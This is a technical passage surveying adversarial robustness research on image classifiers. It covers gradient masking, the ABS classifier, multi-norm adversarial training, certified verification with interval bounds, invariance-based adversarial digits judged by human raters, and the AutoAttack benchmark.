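| Best of all attacks for each image | 1.4; 35% | 1.1; 8% |

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest boundary. If DeepFool and PGD were the only attacks used, the challenge model's measured median distance would be above 4, and the model would look at least four times as robust as the plain network. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5 before they withdrew their claim of L2 robustness.

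On the plain network, the gradient attacks did slightly better than the Boundary Attack, so the Boundary Attack's large lead on the challenge model is a sign of gradient masking rather than of a stronger attack in general. Combining the attacks also helped on the plain network, where the best single attack left 13% accuracy and the combination left 8%.

The masking comes from the network's threshold filters. In the secret challenge network, Tramèr and Boneh found the three filters to be approximately

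$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6(x-0.3)\big),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34(x-0.3)\big),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.86(x-0.7)\big).$$

The thresholds are 0.3 for a black pixel and 0.7 for a white one, which are the furthest values an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 per pixel can reach. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual digits and found that it rose in sharp steps.

Under PGD with an L2 limit of 2, the researchers' own L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, while a network trained against L2 perturbations kept 74.7%. PGD alone therefore made the first network look more robust to L2 perturbations, but adding the Boundary Attack cut its accuracy to 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the L2-trained network.

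A better gradient attack closes only part of the gap. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) replaces the Carlini–Wagner constant $c$ with a simple rule. The attack keeps the perturbation at a fixed length while a gradient step changes its direction, then shortens it slightly if the network mislabels the image and lengthens it if the label is right. In the paper's gradient-based tests, the Mądry defence kept 67.3% accuracy at a length of 1.5, still nearly twice the 35% that Schott and colleagues found. Rony and colleagues reported 87.2% for a network trained on their own attack, but gradient attacks alone are weak evidence for that figure too.

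Schott and colleagues describe the challenge model as overfitting to the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh call the term "overfitting" somewhat unfair, since the model does exactly what it was trained to do.

### Moving epsilon from 0.3 to 0.35

At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the challenge model was more accurate than ABS with rounding, by 88% to 77%. At 0.35, ABS with rounding is more accurate. Half of the challenge model's digits have a minimum distance of 0.34 or less, so its accuracy falls from 88% at 0.3 to about 50% at 0.34, and is below 50% at 0.35. The median minimum distance for ABS with rounding is 0.44, so its accuracy at 0.35 is still above 50%.

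Schott and colleagues call the challenge model's lead at 0.3 an artefact of the threshold, because Mądry and colleagues had trained it for that limit. They prefer the median, which doesn't require choosing an epsilon, but it can also hide differences. The challenge model and the rounded network share a median of 0.34, although at 0.3 the challenge model correctly classified 88% of digits and the rounded network 64%.

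Plotting the full curve of accuracy against epsilon avoids having to choose a single epsilon. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew such curves for newer defences, again keeping the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. They also found that rankings depend heavily on epsilon. Moving it away from the usual value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the rankings under L2, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places under L-infinity.

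Scionis and colleagues rank defences without fixing an epsilon. They find the highest accuracy that any defence reaches at each perturbation size, and score each defence by the gap between its own accuracy curve and the curve of these maximums. The score depends on which defences are compared, and it includes perturbation sizes that may not matter to a particular user.

### A generator for each digit

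ABS replaces the usual network with ten generators, one for each digit. Each is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Here eight numbers, $z$, describe each image. To classify an image $x$, ABS asks how well each generator $G_c$ can reproduce it:

$$\text{score}_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 - D(z)\Big].$$

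The first term penalises the mismatch with the image, and $\sigma$ sets its weight. $D(z)$ penalises unusual settings of the eight numbers. The model outputs the digit with the highest score. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so classifying one image takes 80,000 random settings and 500 gradient steps across the ten digits.

This design limits what a small L2 change can do. Suppose the closest image that the "7" generator can make is 3 away from the input, and the closest "1" is 5 away. Ignoring $D$, a perturbation of length 0.8 can increase the first distance to at most 3.8 and reduce the second to at least 4.2, so the answer remains 7. Only a perturbation of length 1 or more could change it. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated a mean lower bound of 0.690 for the minimum L2 distance. The calculation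 assumes that the search found the best setting for each digit.

ABS did much worse in L-infinity, with 8% accuracy at 0.3. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4, which can easily alter which generator fits best. The version that rounds pixels first resisted such changes but lost most of the L2 robustness, so neither version was robust in all three norms.

The images that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits, which Schott and colleagues took as evidence that ABS relies on features people would recognise. They also started from random noise and changed it to raise each classifier's confidence in a chosen digit. The plain network and the challenge model became highly confident about unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

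ABS is harder to attack fairly than an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues could not compute gradients directly through its search over $z$, so they estimated them numerically and acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They also designed an adaptive attack that moves the image 1% at a time towards the best-fitting image from a wrong generator. At an L2 length of 1.5, ABS kept 85% accuracy against this attack, 83% against the Boundary Attack and 80% against all attacks combined. An attacker could probably obtain a useful gradient by holding the best-fitting $z$ fixed. Another reason to treat these figures with caution is that a different defence that modelled each class separately later fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive tests.

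Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, included both versions of ABS in a comparison, but copied the published figures instead of running new attacks. They noted that these figures are upper bounds. ABS is also hard to apply more widely because it needs a generator for every class, which adds computation, and in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

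### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could resist several kinds of perturbation. They proved that L-infinity and L1 robustness can conflict in a task with one strong feature and many weak ones.

In an example labelled +1, the strong and weak features all point to +1. An L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features, so the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak ones point to −1. An L1 attacker can produce the same pattern from an example labelled −1 by reversing its strong feature. The correct labels are opposite, so the classifier can gain accuracy against one attack only by losing as much against the other.

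Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on MNIST using two methods. One averages the loss over one attack per norm, and the other uses only the attack with the highest loss for each image. The natural score is union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in every norm.

Maini and colleagues proposed a third method, multi steepest descent, which builds one perturbation instead of running three separate attacks. At each step it computes an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 move from the current point, projects each into its own allowed set, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Both groups tested on 1,000 digits, with limits of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1.

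| Training on MNIST | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only (Tramèr and Boneh) | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 only (Tramèr and Boneh) | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| Average loss (Tramèr and Boneh) | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Worst attack (Tramèr and Boneh) | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |
| Average loss (Maini and colleagues) | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
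| Worst attack (Maini and colleagues) | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Multi steepest descent (Maini and colleagues) | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Without a trade-off, one network could match the best specialist in each norm, and union accuracy could reach 71.8%. Tramèr and Boneh's best network fell almost 20 points short. They attribute part of the shortfall to gradient masking, because their multi-norm networks had also learned threshold filters. These filters lower the training loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks without giving real protection.

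The networks trained only on L1 or L2 attacks did not learn this shortcut, even though their training losses were higher than the L-infinity network's loss on the same attacks. Their robustness was real, and better optimisation would have reduced it.

Maini and colleagues found fewer threshold filters in networks trained with their method. They report that it beat worst-attack training by more than 15 points, but that compares it with their own version of worst-attack training. The gain is 6 points over Tramèr and Boneh's original figure, though the two groups used different sets of attacks. The new method was also easier to tune. It exceeded 50% in about 40% of training runs, while worst-attack training exceeded 40% in only 10% of runs.

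On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, multi steepest descent reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the average loss and 34.9% for the worst attack. On MNIST, the worst-attack method had scored higher than the average loss.

### Rotations and shifts

Small rotations and shifts fall outside every norm limit used here. Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. A fine grid of these combinations is small enough to search in full without gradients, so masked gradients cannot inflate the robustness scores.

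The MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks had 91.4% accuracy against those attacks but 0.2% against rotations and shifts. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 94.6% accuracy against them but 0.0% against L-infinity attacks. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image gave 83.8% accuracy against both.

That score is for an attacker who picks one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix them, for example by using half of each allowance in a rotation of up to 15 degrees, a shift of up to 1.5 pixels and an L-infinity change of 0.15. Mixed attacks lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

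Mixing two norms helped the attack much less. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such a mixture is no stronger than the better of its two parts against a linear classifier, though the proof does not extend to rotations. Trained networks are often close to linear near an image.

### Several norms in 2025 and 2026

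Most published defences are still designed for one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under L-infinity. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained for L-infinity.

Training for several norms at once has improved slowly. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start with one network trained against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks. They find a path between the two sets of weights along which the networks stay robust, and pick several networks on that path as specialists. For each image, a router chooses among the specialists at certain layers. An attacker could try to steer an image to the wrong specialist, so Zhang and Wang exclude any specialist that is too weak against the norm it handles worst.

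Zhang and Wang's method reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method they tested. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52%. Multi steepest descent, by then seven years old, was one of their two baselines. They still describe the norms as competing during training, and generating attacks in each norm still takes a lot of computation.

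The conflict can also arise between norm-bounded attacks and "semantic" ones, which alter properties such as colour or orientation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considered 21 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that training against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

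Union scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because there is no standard set of limits. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two settings, with L-infinity limits of 2/255 and 8/255 and L2 limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "union". *Generalist++* (2025) lists a union score of 55.67% for a CIFAR-10 network with 46.24% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 65.09% under L2 attacks. That score is the average of the two accuracies. A true union counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under both kinds of attack, so its union accuracy is at most 46.24%.

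## A classifier proved robust on MNIST, and images whose true label changes

The MNIST scores in the earlier sections come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. Researchers measure it with a verifier, a program that tries to prove for each correctly classified image that no perturbation within epsilon changes the classifier's answer.

The proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same when an image is altered by at most epsilon. At the epsilons used on MNIST, such an alteration sometimes changes the image's true label, and the classifier's unchanged answer is then wrong.

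### Bounds from both sides

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a verifier studies the worst margin within epsilon:

$$m(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{i\neq y}\,\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

The image is robust if $m(x)$ is positive. An attack computes the margin at particular points, and one negative value proves that the image is not robust. A verifier computes a lower bound on $m(x)$, which proves that the image is robust if the bound is positive. If the attack finds no negative margin and the verifier's bound is negative, we still don't know whether the image is robust.

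*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives both bounds for several networks on the same 300 MNIST digits at an epsilon of 0.2. On one network, PGD left 258 digits correctly classified, and a new verifier proved 250 robust. Robust accuracy on this sample is therefore between 83.3% and 86.0%, with eight digits undecided. An established verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 245 of the digits robust.

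The undecided images may or may not be robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an image of an 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts at an epsilon of 0.1. But an exhaustive search found a perturbation within that epsilon that made the network classify it as a 2.

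### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute such a bound. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit in the network, one layer at a time.

Take an invented network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units,

$$h_1=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),$$

and let the right class's margin over the only other class be $h_1-h_2-0.5$. The image $(0.6, 0.4)$ gives $h_1=1.0$ and $h_2=0.2$, so its margin is 0.3 and the answer is right.

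With an epsilon of 0.05, the first pixel ranges from 0.55 to 0.65 and the second from 0.35 to 0.45. Their sum is between 0.9 and 1.1, and their difference is between 0.1 and 0.3. The margin is smallest when $h_1$ is at its lowest and $h_2$ at its highest, which gives $0.9-0.3-0.5=0.1$. This is positive, so the image is robust at 0.05.

| | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $h_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
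| Range of $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin according to the intervals | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| True range of the margin | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the proof fails, although the image is still robust. The intervals combine the lowest $h_1$, which needs a first pixel of 0.5, with the highest $h_2$, which needs a first pixel of 0.7, and no single image has both. In this network, the intervals prove robustness only for epsilons below 0.075, while the true minimum adversarial distance is 0.15.

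For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the calculation is short. If $\mu$ holds the midpoints of the incoming ranges and $r$ holds half their widths, the outgoing ones are

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ replaces each weight by its magnitude. The cost is about that of running the network twice.

### Training a network to suit the verifier

On an ordinary network the ranges widen so much from layer to layer that intervals prove almost nothing. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks on the interval bounds themselves. For each training image they computed a set of pessimistic logits $\hat z$, with the true class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top, and minimised

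$$\kappa\,L(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L(\hat z,y).$$

The weight $\kappa$ started at 1, which gives ordinary training, and fell to 0.5. Epsilon grew slowly from 0 to its full training value. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data with this method took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, while interval training minimises an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the best recent methods as mixtures of these two objectives.

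Interval training changes a network so that the crude bounds become accurate. At an epsilon of 0.3, intervals certified 91.79% of MNIST test digits for Gowal and colleagues' network, and a much slower exact solver raised this only to 91.95%. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) offers an explanation based on a CIFAR-10 network. After interval training, most hidden units output zero for every allowed perturbation, so the perturbation could not pass through them. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of the units could switch between zero and a positive output.

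Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested one interval-trained MNIST network with two verification methods at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the digits, while CROWN, which bounds each unit between two straight lines and usually gives tighter results, certified 34.74%. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* traces CROWN's lower result to its default choice of lines and proves that a different choice always does at least as well as intervals.

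### Exact verification and its cost

An exact verifier determines whether an image is robust by checking both the on and off cases for each uncertain unit. In the two-input example at an epsilon of 0.12, $x_1-x_2$ can be as low as −0.04, so $h_2$ may be on or off. When it is on, the margin is $2x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.06. When it is off, the margin is $x_1+x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.46. The margin is positive in both cases, so the image is robust, although interval bounds cannot prove it.

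Each case is a linear problem that is easy to solve, but the number of cases can double with every uncertain unit, so thirty units can produce more than a billion. Modern verifiers avoid most of them by computing quick bounds first and splitting on a unit only when the bounds are inconclusive. The general problem is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a looser method, and counted the image as vulnerable if neither could prove it robust. The resulting score is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Longer limits can add a lot of computing time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying one method's CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to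 208 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged.

Networks not trained for verification are far harder to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tried to verify an MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3. They could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds, so they list its certified accuracy as about 0%. Under AutoAttack, the same network kept 93.83% accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures, and the near-zero score mostly reflects the verifier's limits.

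Inexact verifiers that use tighter approximations can also be very slow. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one based on semidefinite programming averaged 296 minutes per MNIST image at an epsilon of 0.2.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it stays the same for any change to the image with an L2 size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, this limit is 0.64. The method works for any network because it doesn't analyse the network's units, but $p$ is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee is also weak against L-infinity changes, because an L2 limit of 0.64 on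 a 28×28 MNIST image covers a change to every pixel of only $0.64/28\approx0.023$.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Before interval training, the best certified accuracy at 0.3 that Gowal and colleagues cited was 80.68%. The table gives their results and later ones, all for the 10,000 test digits.

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 98.34% | 91.95% | 85.12% |
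| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 98.18% and 97.83% | 92.98% | 87.94% |
| Mao and colleagues, published 2025 | 98.56% | 93.95% | not tested |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 98.52% | 94.00% | not tested |

Early in training, Zhang and colleagues used intervals for most of the network and CROWN for the final bound, which made training more stable. Their two figures come from different networks. At 0.4, the limit at which Sharma and Chen's adversarial training had failed, their network had 90.53% accuracy under PGD, so its robust accuracy is between 87.94% and 90.53%.

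Public attacks had already lowered the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.00%, so a network with 94.00% certified accuracy is at least six points more robust at 0.3 on the same digits, regardless of any attacks invented later. The certified network loses about one point of clean accuracy on MNIST, since ordinary training reached 99.50% on the architecture that Mao and colleagues used.

The best networks now certify about 200 more test digits than in 2018, and much of that gain came from tuning. The network that reached 94.00% used interval training with later improvements to its starting weights and training schedule. Kaulen and colleagues found that newer methods reached almost the same combinations of clean and certified accuracy, and concluded that interval-based training has probably reached its performance limit on this test. They also chose their settings using the test images,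 which is common in the field, though they criticise it. The proofs for those images still hold, but accuracy on new digits is probably a little lower.

### Changes that alter the digit

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer on an altered image with the original image's label. This is fair only if every change within epsilon leaves the true label alone. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* looked for changes that break this assumption, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. Such an image meets three conditions:

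- It lies within epsilon of the original.
- People see a different digit in it.
- The classifier gives the same answer as before.

Without the limit, the attack would be trivial, because any ordinary 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8.

Rounding each pixel to black or white makes a classifier robust to brightness changes below 0.5, but it also erases real strokes. A stroke with a brightness of 0.49, for example, is plainly visible against black but becomes black when rounded. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows images that look like different digits to a person but become identical after rounding.

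The same paper uses an artificial task to show that ordinary attacks can miss this fault. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A flawed classifier measures each point's length but ignores ten of the dimensions. An ordinary attack moves a point along the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ignored dimensions, and the classifier wrongly puts it on the inner sphere. An invariance attack lengthens an inner point in those dimensions until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier wrongly keeps its old answer. Ordinary attacks fail on every inner point, so they miss this second error. Invariance attacks fail on every outer point.

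### How the altered digits are made

The automated attack on MNIST never consults the classifier. It borrows strokes from real digits of another class:

1. Take a test digit and the training digits with other labels, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, slant them and resize them, to find one that lines up closely with the test digit.
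3. For an L-infinity limit, move every pixel of the test digit towards its value in the aligned digit, by at most epsilon.
4. For L0, find the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and sort them into clusters. Copy different combinations of clusters into the test digit, and use a generative network to judge which combination looks most like the new class.

The L0 version of the attack changed an average of 25.9 pixels in its successful images, and the L-infinity version used the full epsilon. The L-infinity version also targeted chosen pairs of digits, such as 1 to 7 or 1 to 4, because these changes looked more convincing.

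Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, this recipe leaves strokes unique to the old digit brighter than strokes unique to the new one. The old strokes dim from 1 to 0.6, while the new ones brighten from 0 to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made a second set by hand. One of them altered 50 random test digits, using an image editor that enforced the limit, until each seemed to show a different digit.

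### What 40 people saw

Forty people each labelled 50 unaltered digits and 50 altered images drawn at random. The automated attacks supplied 100 images for each setting. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a new label.

| Images | Share that changed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
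| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The raters were reliable on unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Some of the automated figures are probably a little high for the stated rule. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes for L0 and 14 for L-infinity at 0.3, but its table lists 55% and 21%. For L0, 34 images kept their label and 18 produced no consensus, so 48 successes would bring the total to 100. The larger figures may count every image whose most common label changed, which is the rule both papers used to choose images for testing classifiers.

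Tramèr and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the automatically generated images whose label people judged to have changed, and counted how often each classifier gave the new label.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defence, for L0 | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
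| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks changes outside the limits that the defence claims to withstand. All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

The undefended network did best in every column, but the column for 0.3 covers only 21 images, so 33% is just seven images. The ranking also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the robust classifiers had the same L0 scores as here, but the undefended one scored 54%, slightly below ABS and the L-infinity network.

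A better-controlled test held the architecture fixed and varied only the epsilon used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. As that epsilon rose, the networks withstood larger ordinary attacks but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. This is stronger evidence that robust training itself causes this disagreement.

### The certified network

One of Zhang and colleagues' networks has a certified accuracy of 87% at an epsilon of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 automatically generated images at that limit, including those to which people still gave the original label. The network gave the original label to 96% of the images, and its labels matched people's on 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%.

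Those two scores, 63% and 12%, are what a classifier would get if it always kept its old answer, because people gave new labels to 37% and 88% of the images. The proof is correct, so once an image has a certificate at 0.4, the network must give the old label to every image within that distance. This includes edited digits that people now read differently, which the network therefore gets wrong.

The same reasoning applies, with less force, at a limit of 0.3. If the hand-edited sample is typical, 26% of digits can change their true label within that limit, so a network certified on 94% of digits must give a wrong answer near at least 20% of all digits. This estimate is rough because it comes from 50 digits and one editor, though a more skilful editor could only raise the share of digits that change.

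### The argument, premise by premise

Behind these results is a general argument that does not depend on how a classifier works or how anyone trained it:

1. People's judgement decides the true label. For an image $x$, the nearest image that people put in another class is at a distance $\epsilon^*(x)$.
2. The classifier labels $x$ correctly and gives the same label to every image within $\epsilon$.
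3. $\epsilon$ is at least as large as $\epsilon^*(x)$.

The nearest image of the other class is therefore inside the region where the classifier must keep its old answer, so the classifier gets that image wrong. This differs from the grey-image argument, which shows that no classifier can be robust on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.5, because here a robust classifier exists and its robustness causes the error.

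A certificate proves premise 2, and premise 1 is hard to dispute for handwritten digits. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on premise 3, which the labelling study supports for most digits at 0.4 but only a minority at 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that too small an epsilon also has a drawback, which makes the choice of epsilon a trade-off. Norms do not match perception, so some images farther away than $\epsilon^*(x)$ still show the original digit. If epsilon is small enough to avoid forced errors, the guarantee does not cover those images, and the classifier may get them wrong. This claim is weaker than the first, because too large an epsilon forces errors, whereas a classifier with a small epsilon could still be right everywhere, although the guarantee would not prove it.

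A better distance measure would remove the conflict if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But finding such a measure is provably as hard as solving the classification task, because a single reference image of each digit would then be enough to label any new image by its nearest neighbour.

They propose that a classifier can ignore real strokes and still score 98% on the test set because MNIST is too tidy. Its digits are centred and upright, so crude properties predict the label better than they would for handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and survives pixel changes of 0.4. A network can rely on such clues because the test set contains no images like the edited ones.

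### Choosing a smaller epsilon, or one for each image

Reducing epsilon until premise 3 fails prevents the forced errors, and on MNIST it sacrifices little accuracy. At an epsilon of 0.1, the best network of Mao and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 98.52% and a clean accuracy of 99.16%. The labelling study did not test changes of 0.1, but they are much too faint to draw a convincing stroke on a black background.

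Tramèr and colleagues object that even networks trained at epsilons below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the altered digits. Those digits had changes of 0.3 or 0.4, far outside the region such training covers. The errors are a side effect that does not follow from the argument, and a different training method might avoid them. Reducing epsilon also gives up protection against larger changes that leave the digit readable. For example, an MNIST network trained at 0.3 kept only 7% accuracy under PGD at 0.4.

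Epsilon could instead vary from image to image, staying just below $\epsilon^*(x)$. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives some support for this. It found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and it warns that a single limit may not suit all the data. But $\epsilon^*(x)$ is hard to measure. A successful edit puts an upper bound on it, but a failed edit doesn't establish a lower bound, because the editor may have missed a way to change the label. Proving that no smaller change would alter the label requires a reliable model of human judgement, which is what the classifier was supposed to provide. Even a correct limit for each image would treat a harmless change of shade and a new stroke alike if their largest pixel changes were equal.

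Another remedy is to train the network to ignore changes that should not matter. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits, then attacked them within epsilon and trained networks on the results. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts. High robust accuracy at large epsilons also became harder to reach, as expected if some of that robustness is a mistake. Networks trained this way at large epsilons still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

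### Is the effect peculiar to MNIST?

The effect is easiest to produce on MNIST. Its nearly black-and-white pixels allow training at epsilons large enough to change which digit an image shows, and the images are tidy enough for a classifier to do well using the features that survive such perturbations. Both papers acknowledge that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they use it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations.

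The argument applies to any images if epsilon is large enough. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier with a guarantee at that length would have to keep the same label after either change. The same problem arises wherever the object is small, because covering it changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

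These examples show that perturbations can change an image's true label, but not that existing classifiers are robust enough to miss the change. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites two defences that aimed for robustness at 32/255, four times the usual limit of 8/255. Other researchers had already blended one class into another at 32/255. Sharif and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with people also went well beyond 8/255. Neither result establishes premise 3 at 8/255, so we can't assume that the errors forced on MNIST networks at 0.4 also occur in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

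## AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks for comparing defences

Few defences come with a useful certificate, so researchers compare them mostly by attacking them. Until 2020, the designers of a defence usually chose the attack and its settings themselves, which made their scores hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every network. The paper re-tested 49 published scores for non-random defences, and AutoAttack lowered 48 of them.

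### PGD with an automatic step size

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), needs only a number of steps and adjusts the step size as it runs:

1. Start with a step size of twice epsilon, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. At each step, combine three quarters of the new gradient move with a quarter of the previous move.
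3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
4. After each halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far.

In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets the search explore the allowed set with large steps, and the later, shorter stretches refine the best point it found. A run with more steps explores for longer.

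Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a fixed step of twice epsilon worked best because it made the search partly random. The average gain was small, with accuracy falling to 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single PGD version. Changing the loss had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy under APGD to 48.53%.

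### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Defensive distillation had already shown that large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

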